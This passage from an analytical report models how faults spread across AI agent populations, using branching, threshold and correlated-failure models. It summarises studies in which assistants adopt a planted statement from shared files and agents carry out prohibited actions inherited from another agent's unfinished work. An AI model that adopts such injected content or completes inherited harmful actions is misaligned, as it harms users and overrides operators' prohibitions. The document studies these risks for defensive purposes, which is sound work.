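An assistant becomes affected only if it reads a file containing the statement and then adopts the statement. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured the two probabilities separately. After reading such a file, Luna assistants adopted the statement in 69% of cases, Kimi-K2.6 in 76%, GPT-OSS-120B in 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 100%. But only 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read contained the statement, depending on the model. Multiplying the lowest figure for each probability gives a 12% chance of becoming affected per file read, and multiplying the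 highest gives 55%.

Encounters were rarer because affected assistants often left the statement out of what they wrote. Files by GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it 83% to 86% of the time, and files by the other two models about half as often. However, the researchers found no measurable loss of the statement from the assistants' memory over 15 time steps. Because no assistant recovered, R in these experiments depends partly on how long the run lasts.

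Wu and colleagues at Tencent found a similar gap between exposed and unexposed agents in RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 office and technical tasks such as releasing software, handling refunds and preserving legal records. They gave each agent three versions of every task: a legitimate job, a direct request to do something prohibited, and a job that another agent had left half-finished, with the prohibited action about to happen. A log outside the agent's control recorded whether the agent carried out the action.

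In the main comparison of four models, agents caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, 10–90% of tasks with direct requests for harmful actions, and 40–95% of tasks with inherited unsafe work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, carried out 40% of the prohibited actions when asked directly and 85% when it inherited unsafe work. It caused harm only in the inherited version in nine of the 20 tasks, and only in the direct-request version in none. Safety tests that use direct requests can therefore underestimate how readily an agent adopts a fault from another agent.

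Harm also depends on the amount of inherited work. It fell to 0–20% when two of the models received only the first quarter, half or three quarters of that work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm, but it also finished none of those tasks safely. Of its 60 attempts, 22 timed out and 38 ended unresolved, which would look like resistance if only harmful actions were counted.

The 0–5% figure is weak evidence of how often seeds arise. Each model did each task once, and with no failures in 20 attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is still 13.9%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 normal tasks without a failure, and the mix of tasks would also have to be realistic. Wu and colleagues prepared the unsafe work for the test, so natural failures may be either more persuasive or less persuasive than the ones they tested.

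The tests also could not show a cascade, because each one stopped after a single handoff and nobody checked whether the recipient would have passed the unsafe plan on. If recipients always did, R would exceed 1 once an affected agent made more than about 1.1 handoffs at a 95% adoption rate, or 2.5 at a 40% rate. A cascade might therefore need little contact, but the experiment did not measure how many handoffs agents make.

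### How unequal the spreading was

To follow spread for longer, *Share-Borne AI Virus* added three larger settings, each with 30 assistants, three original files and up to 60 time steps. The researchers ran each setting once per model, for 12 runs in total, and used the order in which assistants read files to reconstruct which assistants had affected which others. The table lists the time steps at which the spreading assistants themselves became affected.

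| Model | Reach | R, steps 0–15 | R, steps 16–30 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

R started above 1 for every model and fell as unaffected assistants ran out. The early values come from only 19 to 30 assistants per model. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant affected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.1. All 12 runs produced an outbreak, but this is weak evidence about the chance of take-off because the researchers designed the file exchanges so that outbreaks would not die out.

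Across the 12 runs, 53% of affected assistants passed the statement to no one, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Some of this inequality is luck. Of the 318 affected assistants, 32 were designated starting points, so the other 286 can account for at most 286 transmissions, an average of 0.9 per affected assistant. If all had been equally contagious, a Poisson distribution with that mean would still leave 41% passing the statement to no one and give the top 20% about 53% of transmissions. The observed pattern is more unequal than that, so luck explains only part of the inequality.

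Timing explains another part, because assistants affected near the end had little chance to spread anything. Among those affected by step 30, 43% passed the statement to no one, and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

All the assistants in a run used the same model, so differences in how many others they affected came mainly from opportunity, unlike in human diseases, where some people are biologically more infectious than others. The three largest spreaders affected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run. Being well connected did not make assistants more susceptible. Among those with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually became affected.

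However, a wide readership alone did not make an assistant a major spreader. Luna's assistants worked in the same three settings, yet none affected more than three others, and the top 20% caused 49% of transmissions, no more than expected by chance. This is probably because Luna often omitted the statement from its files, so even a widely read assistant seldom passed it to many others.

Much of the spread came from single files. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file from step 5 directly affected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 affected assistants when later transmissions are included. In another run, the first assistant to read one of the original files did not adopt the statement, but three later readers did, and 25 of the 28 affected assistants traced back to them. Resetting an affected assistant leaves such files available for others to read. Screening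 the most widely read files would probably prevent more spread than screening the same number at random.

One exposure was usually enough to affect an assistant. Of the 286 affected assistants outside the starting points, 256 had read no file known to carry the statement before the one that affected them. The structure of the network matters more in groups where agents need several exposures.

### Why projections come out higher

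Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, project an R of 21 to 32 for a population of 40,000 agents, at least ten times the values measured in the file-sharing runs. Their projection starts from real tests. In 2,250 trials with five models, an affected agent succeeded in passing on the fault in 40% to 84% of trials, depending on the recipient's model. The rest of the calculation is assumption: every affected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction, and operators clean up 5% of affected agents per cycle. With c contacts, success rate p and clean-up rate γ, the formula is

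R = ln(1 + cp) / −ln(1 − γ)

The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates. For the most resistant model, this gives ln(1 + 5 × 0.40) / −ln(0.95) = 1.099/0.0513, or about 21.

In the projection, a clean-up rate of 5% leaves an agent affected for 20 cycles on average, long enough for 100 contacts. In the large file-sharing runs, the 360 assistants formed 1,299 distinct pairs of writer and reader, or 3.6 readers per assistant over the whole run. Even if every reader had picked up the fault, the average R could not have reached 21. The projection is higher because it assumes many more contacts and counts repeated contacts as new ones. The chance of passing on the fault in a single contact does not explain the gap, since adoption in the file-sharing study was at least as high, at 69% to 100%.

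Zhang and colleagues also calculate a case in which operators clean up half of all affected agents per cycle. With five contacts per cycle, R falls to between 1.6 and 2.4, close to the measured values, and between 37% and 58% of agents remain affected in the long run. They conclude that frequent clean-up alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. But with one contact per cycle, the same clean-up and the average success rate of 63%, R is 0.7 and the outbreak dies out. Their conclusion therefore depends on the contact rate, which they assumed rather than measured. The projection also gives every agent the same number of contacts, which rules out overdispersion, so it cannot be used to estimate how many outbreaks would end after the first few agents. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, because real channels are busier, people may notice odd requests and some operators change the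 default settings.

An estimate can also overshoot when researchers measure its factors one at a time. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, studied coding agents that write their own software tools, store them in a library and consult stored tools when they write new ones. A faulty tool can become the pattern for further faulty tools, so what reproduces here is a stored tool and not a deployment. They estimated R as

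R ≈ c × q × φ

where c is now the probability that the agent copies the fault from a tool it has looked up, q is the average number of times it looks up a given faulty tool per round, and φ is the share of new tools that stay in the library. To see whether the copies could sustain themselves, they removed the original faulty tools after the first round and followed the library for five more.

The estimated R was above 1 for all six models, ranging from 1.30 to 7.33. The actual growth factor per round ranged from 0.46 to 1.15 and exceeded 1 for only two models. Part of this gap arises because growth is measured using the share of tasks that produced a faulty tool, which cannot exceed 100%. For the model Qwen3, that share started at 35%, so it could not grow by more than 24% a round for five rounds.

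That ceiling cannot explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimated R was 0.45 × 12.3 × 0.995 = 5.5 but whose faulty tools almost disappeared. The researchers had measured q by adding each faulty tool to the original library on its own, but in the real library it competed with all the other new tools for five places in each search result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's faulty copies suited only a narrow set of tasks, and after the originals were removed, the copies appeared in none of 765 searches. Qwen3 wrote more general tools, which kept turning up for unrelated tasks. It also copied the fault from its own tools more often (63% of the time) than from the originals (44%).

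## Networks and thresholds: when one exposure is not enough

In the file-sharing experiments, a single file was usually enough to make an assistant adopt a statement. In other situations, an agent may act only after several others have. If each exposure has an independent 30% chance of affecting an agent, two exposures have a 51% chance of affecting it. If the agent instead waits until two of its contacts have acted, the first exposure has no effect on its own and the second makes the agent act. Branching models fit the first case because they treat every exposure as a separate chance. When agents have a threshold, the outcome also depends on how many contacts each agent has.

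### The threshold model

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, proposed a threshold rule for adoption. Each agent observes k contacts and permanently adopts a behaviour once at least a fraction φ of them have adopted it. With a threshold of 30%, an agent with three contacts adopts after one of them has, because one in three is 33%, while an agent with four contacts needs two. Watts calls an agent vulnerable if one contact's adoption is enough to make it adopt, which requires k to be at most 1/φ, and stable otherwise.

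In a large random network, a single seed can at first spread only through vulnerable agents, because hardly anyone has two affected contacts yet. Now follow one exposure. Agents with many contacts are at the end of more links, so the exposed agent has k contacts with probability k × p_k / z, where p_k is the share of agents with k contacts and z is the average number of contacts. If the agent is vulnerable, it adopts and exposes its other k − 1 contacts. A single seed can set off a global cascade, meaning one that reaches a sizeable share of even a huge network, if

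Σ k(k − 1) v_k p_k / z > 1

where v_k is the share of agents with k contacts that are vulnerable. The left side is the average number of new exposures that each exposure leads to, so this is the threshold version of the condition that R exceeds 1. Here is an invented network in which every agent has a threshold of 30% and either three or four contacts:

| Agents with three contacts | Agents with four contacts | Average contacts | New exposures per exposure | Global cascade possible |
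|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 75% | 25% | 3.25 | 1.38 | yes |
| 50% | 50% | 3.5 | 0.86 | no |
| 0% | 100% | 4 | 0 | no |

Extra contacts make a threshold network safer, because each contact has less influence. In very sparse networks, though, they make cascades more likely by adding links for them to spread along. In Watts's simulations with a threshold of 18%, global cascades occurred only when agents had between about one and six contacts on average.

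At the sparse end of that range, cascade sizes follow the same power law, with exponent −3/2, as in a critical branching process. At the dense end, nearly every cascade dies out immediately, but a rare one takes over almost the whole network, because stable agents adopt once several of their contacts have. In 1,000 trials with an average of 6.14 contacts per agent, Watts saw one global cascade and otherwise only tiny ones. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a test of 1,000 faults has a 37% chance of missing such cascades.

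Watts found that global cascades are possible in more networks when agents' thresholds vary, because some easily tipped agents are also well connected. They are possible in fewer networks when agents' numbers of contacts vary, because the agents that one contact can tip then tend to have few contacts themselves. But a seed with many contacts is more likely to start a global cascade, and near the limits of the range in which such cascades are possible, its chance of doing so is roughly proportional to its number of contacts.

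### How AI agents respond to their contacts

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured the rule that AI agents follow when deciding whether to share a post. Their agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, with instructions to act as a social media user who wants engagement. Each agent read a post, was told that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post, and answered whether it would share it. Baumann and Starnini asked 200 times for each combination of m and k, for four posts about migration, policing and guns. The fraction of yes answers is f(m, k), the probability of sharing at a single exposure.

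Both the number and the fraction of contacts affected whether the agents shared a post. With 2 of 10 contacts, they shared at most 1% of the time, but with 20 of 100, the same fraction, they shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The number needed to make sharing more likely than not also rose with the total, from about 6 or 7 of 20 contacts to 9 to 15 of 50 and 12 to 18 of 152.

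The same model can need one exposure before it shares one message and several before it shares another. When one of an agent's two contacts had shared a post, the agent practically always shared it too if it was the post on gun rights, but only 4% of the time if it said that migration must be stopped.

To get from single answers to cascades, Baumann and Starnini had to allow for repeated chances, because an agent reconsidered each time another contact shared the post. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

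F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

If the first three exposures have probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, the probability that at least one takes effect is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. The paper puts F into a mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular contacts with averages, and compares the results with full simulations in which 1,000 agents per network queried the model at every decision. Two of the three network types were random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. The third had a few highly connected hubs.

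The theory closely predicted the average reach of the cascades and the share of initial sharers at which they tipped from small to global. On the hub networks, this share was between 4% and 13%, depending on the post. One post, on defunding the police, spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini note that the good match is expected. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so f(m, k) describes them completely.

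The predictions did badly when they ignored the number of contacts each agent had. Earlier studies had measured a single response and applied it to every agent. Baumann and Starnini imitated this by averaging f over all the numbers of contacts in a network. The predicted reach was then off by 14 percentage points on average and by 36 in the worst combination of post and network. On the hub networks, the averaged response predicted a global cascade even if only 1% of agents or fewer shared the post initially. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of those networks but 94% of the weight in the average, and such agents share when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared.

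Better weighting reduced the mean error to about 8 points. A response measured in one large group of 155 contacts usually did worse than the simple average. Treating that response as a fraction predicted that 0.5% of initial sharers would tip every network, while treating it as a count predicted almost no spread. The errors also differed in direction, so no standard correction would work. For the gun-rights post on the sparsest network, averaging missed a real global cascade and underestimated its reach by up to 50 points.

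These results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts, on artificial networks in which an agent's contacts are rarely linked to one another. Agents that shared a post never withdrew it, so the experiment leaves out correction. Real agents remember earlier exchanges and see who said what, which would add variables to f. Even without those variables, covering every number of contacts up to 155 took about two million queries per post.

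### The contact matrix

A much cheaper criterion needs only three numbers. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derived it for teams of agents that read one another's messages. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds an error in round t. In each round, the agent drops the error with probability δ, the correction rate. If it doesn't hold the error, every incoming message that contains it has an independent chance β, the adoption rate, of passing it on:

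s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β s_j(t))]

The product Π runs over all agents j that agent i reads. Repeated exposures add up here, but there is no threshold. While the error is still rare, the expression in square brackets is approximately β times the sum of the s_j. One round then multiplies the list of probabilities by (1 − δ)I + βA, where the contact matrix A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. If Λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, the error eventually grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βΛ per round. It spreads if

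βΛ / δ > 1

In a team of five, Λ is 4 if everyone reads everyone, 2 if four agents exchange messages only with a hub, and 0 in a one-way chain. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by introducing a meaningless codeword and following it for five rounds, with 20 runs per structure:

| Team structure | Λ | Adoption rate β | Correction rate δ | Final reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
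| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |

The fitted curves follow the data closely, but they use two free parameters to fit four time steps. The adoption rate also depends on the team's structure, so a rate measured in one team can't simply be used for another. The rate per message is 37% in the fully connected team and 92% in the chain. However, an agent in the fully connected team that reads messages from four affected colleagues has an 84% chance of adopting the codeword in that round, which is not far below the chain's rate.

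The chain also shows a limit of the criterion. Its ratio is 0, which should mean no spread, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The eigenvalue describes growth that can continue indefinitely, which requires a loop. In a one-way chain, an error passes each agent once and then stops, but by then it may have affected all of them. The criterion can also predict growth when little spread occurs. When Xie and colleagues added strict checks on the messages in a hub team, reach fell from 80% to 4%, although βΛ still exceeded δ by 0.07. At 7% growth a round, doubling takes about ten rounds, and the task ended before the growth had much effect. The criterion is better suited to large populations that interact for a long time than to small teams with short tasks. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic and warn that the ratio becomes unreliable when δ is close to zero.

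They also tested a meaningful statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, in six software frameworks for building agent teams. It reached every agent in five frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth, even though some teams included a reviewer. The notice began in the first agent's standing instructions, where it probably had more influence than an accidental mistake would. In two hub-based frameworks, the infection rate was 100% when the error started at the hub, but 16% and 10% when it started with a worker.

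### Chains that correct and loops that amplify

Errors can also shrink as they move along a chain, because each agent can correct what it receives. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three models wrote about a topic in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far its claims lacked factual support. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in chains of two and from 0.42 to 0.27 in chains of three, which are ratios of 0.84 and 0.64. From one agent to the next, 55% of the claims they tracked were corrected or weakened and 7% got worse. Another 15% disappeared or were overcorrected, which helps explain why factual accuracy in the longer chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

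Part of this improvement may come from the order of the models. Jamshidi and colleagues' averages for each model imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so a lower score later in the chain could reflect a different model. In a separate comparison, a model that revised its own answer scored 0.37, against 0.42 for a single attempt. Revision therefore seems to help, but probably less than the chain results suggest.

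A feedback loop between AI tools can make their combined error larger than the sum of their separate errors. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) simulated AI tools for scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals in a medical practice with 1,000 synthetic patients. Its amplification factor is the combined error divided by the sum of the tools' separate errors, so a factor of 1 means that the errors add up. Documentation and coding together had a factor of 0.50 because their errors partly cancelled. All five tools in a line had a factor of 1.01, which rose to 2.25 when referrals fed back into scheduling.

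The errors add up much as they do in a branching process with R below 1. If 55% of each error returns to the start, the total is 1/(1 − 0.55), or about 2.2 times the original. In the contact matrix, a single link from the last agent of a chain back to the first likewise raises Λ from 0 to 1. The simulation used published error rates for some of its inputs, but nobody measured the factor of 2.25 in a working practice. Its 95% range of 2.03 to 2.49 does not account for a mistake in the assumed strength of the loop.

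### Herding and early choices

Showing agents how popular each option is also creates a feedback loop, since each choice changes what later agents see. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a version of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unknown songs while seeing how often others had downloaded them. Each AI agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about others, while another 16 groups of 720 agents saw the running count of recommendations in their own group. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs were at the top of the list.

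The groups had the same songs and the same model, so differences between them came from chance events that the counts amplified. With counts visible, a song's share of recommendations varied far more between groups than it did without them. This variation was more than twice as large as among people for models that don't reason step by step before answering, and modestly larger for reasoning models. The first 30 agents, about 4% of a group, had a lasting influence. Their choices predicted the later popularity of songs better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did. This held for 12 of 13 models with unsorted lists and for all 13 with sorted lists.

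Hashemi and colleagues then tested whether the groups corrected themselves by comparing the popularity of songs in the first and second halves of each run with the ranking by independent agents. Human choices moved towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 groups. With sorted lists, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Among AI agents, the changes went in both directions, and with sorted lists they averaged about zero. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks herded less, but this did not guarantee that they would correct early mistakes.

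The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to different songs and chose how many to try. The difference between AI groups with and without visible counts is more reliable, because only the information about others changed. Correction might still appear in groups larger than 720. If agents choose software packages or sources by popularity in the same way, a faulty option that gets ahead early could stay ahead, and testing the agents one by one would not show which option will get ahead.

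### How predictable is the size of one cascade?

A forecaster can know the average cascade size and still be unable to predict the size of a single cascade. Suppose half of all faults have an R of 0.5 and the other half an R of 0.9, and the forecaster knows which is which. Under the Poisson branching model, the mean cascade sizes are 2 and 10. This difference contributes 16 to the variance of cascade sizes, while chance contributes 452. Knowing R exactly therefore explains only about 3% of the variance.

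Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, describe this as a split between skill, meaning stable properties that a forecaster could in principle know beforehand, and luck. The best possible forecast explains

1 − (average variance among cascades with the same skill) / (total variance)

A study of 852 million Twitter posts containing links tested how much of the variance in the number of retweets a forecaster can explain in practice. The best model, which used information about the author, the content and earlier successes, explained 42%, or 48% for posts with complete data. The author's average number of past retweets alone explained almost as much. The content alone explained less than 5%.

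Twitter cascades are more predictable than the faults in the branching example because their starting points differ so much. The most followed author had 76 million followers, while most authors had no more than a few hundred. The starting point also matters for AI agents, as it did for the hub teams and the widely read files, so a forecaster should find out who reads the failed component's output. But few AI systems have a record of past cascades like an author's retweet history. In simulations of a network with seven million users, Martin and colleagues found that much better forecasts were possible in principle. The improvement shrank when posts varied in appeal or when the forecaster's estimate of that appeal was slightly wrong.

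The reach of a cascade is hardest to predict near a tipping point. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, the average reach of 100 cascades near that point had a standard error of up to 0.04, which implies a standard deviation of up to about 40 percentage points between individual cascades. The spread was this wide because some cascades took over the network and others with the same share of initial sharers did not. Near a tipping point, it is therefore more useful to forecast the probability of a global cascade than an average size.

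Forecasts improve once a cascade is under way. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) proposes predicting whether a cascade that has reached size k will grow to 2k. It argues against estimating the final size from a short initial portion, because almost all cascades are small. About half of the cascades that reach size k double, so a forecast must be right more than half the time to beat chance, and forecasters can repeat it at every size. For an incident that has reached 50 deployments, they would estimate the chance that it reaches 100. Martin and colleagues call this approach "peeking". It can help a company decide how strongly to respond, but it comes too late to show which systems to change before the first failure.

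## Shared models: many failures from one cause

A fault in a shared model can hit every deployment at once, whereas a cascade takes time because each affected deployment has to reach the next one. In the running example of 1,000 deployments with a 1% monthly failure rate, correlation between failures leaves the mean at 10 a month but changes how far a single month's count can be from that mean.

### What correlation costs

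Each deployment contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the monthly number of failures, where p is its chance of failing that month. Each pair of deployments adds twice its covariance, which is zero if the two are independent. In the running example, if deployments fail independently, the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3, so more than 99% of months have between 3 and 20 failures.

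Now let every pair have the same failure correlation, ρ. By the definition of correlation, the covariance of a pair is ρp(1 − p). There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the variance is

Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.1, the bracket equals 100.9, and the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 32. If one deployment fails, any given other one then has a 10.9% chance of failing in the same month, instead of 1%. Even ρ = 0.01, which raises that chance only to 2%, more than triples the standard deviation, because there are almost half a million pairs of deployments.

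Dividing N by the bracket gives the effective number:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number of deployments is how many independent deployments would average out as well as the N correlated ones. At ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 deployments are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones. Adding more barely raises the effective number, which cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 10 here.

Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, treats AI subscriptions as an insurance portfolio and notes that if users are independent, the standard deviation relative to the mean shrinks with the square root of their number. When a fleet of independent deployments grows from 1,000 to a million, the standard deviation falls from 31% of the mean to 1%. With a correlation of 0.1 between deployments, it stays at about 315%.

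### Good months and bad months

The variance formula doesn't give the probability of a particular number of failures in a month. For that we need a model of how the failures come to be related, and the usual starting point is the beta-binomial. In this model, all deployments share a failure probability, θ, which is drawn each month from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over numbers between 0 and 1). Given θ, the deployments fail independently.

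A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which applies the model to repeated attempts by an AI system at the same problem, derives the mean as a/(a + b) and the correlation as 1/(a + b + 1). Solving for the parameters gives

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

For p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. The distribution is very lopsided, with θ below about 0.003% in half of all months and above 10% in one month in 40. The probability that nothing fails is 65%. This is the average of (1 − θ)^N over the distribution, which equals B(a, b + N)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function.

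| Failure correlation ρ | Effective number | Standard deviation | Months with no failure | Months with 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 4.4 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 10.4 | 9% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 31.6 | 65% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 99.5 | 99% | 1% |

The mean is 10 in every row. The effective number describes only the variance. Ten independent deployments would have no failure in 90% of months, compared with 65% for the correlated fleet.

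Clustering also makes months with at least one seed less common. With independent failures, at least one deployment fails in 99.996% of months. At ρ = 0.1 this drops to 35%, but a month with any failures has 29 on average. If failures can also spread, with R = 1.5, each seed has a 58% chance of starting a cascade that takes off. A take-off then occurs in 99.7% of months if the seeds are independent, but in only about 32% if they cluster, often with many seeds at once. Multiplying the mean number of seeds by the chance of take-off therefore badly overestimates how often outbreaks begin.

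Quiet months are also misleading in testing. If months are independent, a three-month pilot of the entire fleet has a 27% chance of showing no failures, even though the expected number is 30.

*Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) points out that the beta-binomial rests on two assumptions that nobody can verify. The first is that the deployments could belong to an endless series of interchangeable ones, and the second is that θ follows a beta distribution. Deployments are not interchangeable when they run different versions or receive different kinds of requests. The 65% depends on the choice of the beta-binomial, whereas the standard deviation of 32 holds for any model with the same p and average ρ.

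### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because power plants rely on spare equipment. If two pumps each have a 1% chance of failing to start and their failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. When a single manufacturing error or bad maintenance procedure can disable both, the spare gives much less protection than this calculation suggests.

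The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable every component in the group, and that the rest are independent. With β = 0.1, the two pumps fail together with a probability of about 0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² = 0.108%, nearly 11 times the probability if all their failures were independent. Almost all of that 0.108% comes from shared causes, so adding a third or fourth pump would barely reduce it.

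Analysts often have to choose β without much data. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a scoring method with eight categories, each graded from A (worst) to E (best). The analyst adds up the points for the grades and divides by 51,000, which gives β = 0.3 if every grade is A and 0.001 if every grade is E. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) assumes β is between 2% and 20% within one system, and between 0.02% and 2% across a whole plant.

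For the fleet, β = 0.1 means that a shared fault makes all 1,000 deployments fail in one month out of 1,000. In the other months there are about nine independent failures. The failure correlation is about 0.1 and the standard deviation about 32, the same as in the beta-binomial example. But months without a failure, which made up 65% of months in that example, almost never happen here. An operator would see roughly nine failures a month for decades and could reasonably conclude that they were independent.

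The beta factor's weakness is its assumption that a shared cause disables either every component in a group or none. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 405 common-cause events at American nuclear plants between 1997 and 2020, of which only 69, or 17%, were complete failures of the group. Regulators and plant operators now mostly use richer models, such as the alpha-factor model, which has separate parameters for the share of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

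In groups of two motor-driven pumps, 1.07% of failures to start disable both pumps. The share is 1.5% when the cause is a design error, 1.9% when it is a human error and 3.5% when it is environmental, such as debris or extreme temperatures.

These are shares of events, while β is a share of failed components. 100 pump events involve about 101 failed pumps, and 2.1% of those pumps failed together with the other pump, so β is about twice the alpha factor. The difference is far larger in a big fleet. If one event in 1,000 hits all 1,000 deployments and each of the others hits one, common causes account for 0.1% of events and half of failed deployments. An incident database that records one line per event, without the number of deployments, would make shared faults look negligible.

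The nuclear values are unsuitable for AI. Ma and Zhang's team found that even within a plant, rates for one kind of equipment are a poor guide to another. Before they added each component's own data, their estimates were two to three times higher than the generic ones for strainers and 40% to 70% lower for pumps. Copies of a model are also more alike than two pumps, because they have the same weights and so the same design flaws. But users send them different requests, which may keep a flaw from showing everywhere at once.

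The nuclear study distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse in software. In the first, redundant copies of a program contain the same hidden error, and analysts need a rate such as β or an alpha factor. In the second, several systems depend on one digital component and all stop when it fails. The study recommends showing these dependencies explicitly in the risk model. For AI, a flaw in a model's training belongs to the first kind, and an outage of the server that all deployments call belongs to the second. Operators can list the servers in advance, but they don't yet know what the hidden flaws are.

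Data is scarce even for nuclear plants, where common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but the researchers call it one of the biggest difficulties for future estimates.

### Copulas and joint extremes

Banks face the same problem when they estimate how many borrowers will default together, given each borrower's chance of default. Their models often give each borrower a hidden score, based partly on factors shared with other borrowers, and count a default when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold sets the individual probability. A copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, describes how the scores move together. Frey and McNeil (2001) showed that once the individual probabilities are fixed, the copula determines the distribution of the number of defaults. Their simulations showed that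 the choice of copula affects this distribution even when the correlation between the scores stays the same.

The correlation between scores differs from the correlation between failures, and *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution* gives them separate symbols. If the scores follow a joint bell curve (a normal copula) and the chance of failure is 1%, a score correlation of 0.2 produces a failure correlation of only 0.024. A failure correlation of ρ = 0.1 requires a score correlation of about 0.46. Putting 0.2 into the variance formula instead of 0.024 makes the variance about eight times too large.

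Here are four versions of the fleet. They all have a mean of 10 failures a month, and the last three all have ρ = 0.1:

| Model | No failure | 100 or more fail | 500 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Beta-binomial | 65% | 2.6% | 0.005% |
| Normal copula | 47% | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| Beta factor | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Models that agree on both the mean and the correlation differ by a factor of 20 in the probability that half the fleet fails in the same month. Even a precise estimate of ρ therefore isn't enough to determine how likely the worst months are. Neither of the middle two models has strong support in the field it comes from. The paper on correlation structures also inferred a distribution of defaults from the prices of Japanese credit derivatives in August 2005, and that distribution had more medium-sized clusters than the beta-binomial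 or the normal copula.

A weakness of the normal copula is that the rarer a failure is, the less likely a second deployment is to fail when the first does. Suppose two deployments' scores have a correlation of 0.5. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the second fails in 12.9% of the cases in which the first does. For a more severe failure with a 0.1% chance, this share falls to 5.4%, and at 0.01% it is 2.3%. Statisticians call the limit of this share, as the chance of failure approaches zero, the tail dependence coefficient. For a normal copula, it is zero at any correlation below 1.

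In a t copula, one further random factor stretches or shrinks all the scores together, so an extreme month tends to be extreme for everyone. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) notes that fewer degrees of freedom mean stronger dependence in the tail. With four degrees of freedom, the same score correlation of 0.5 and an individual failure chance of 1%, the second deployment fails in 29% of the cases where the first does. This share levels off at about 25% for rarer failures. Even with a score correlation of zero, the shared factor keeps the deployments dependent, and the share is about 9% at the 1% level.

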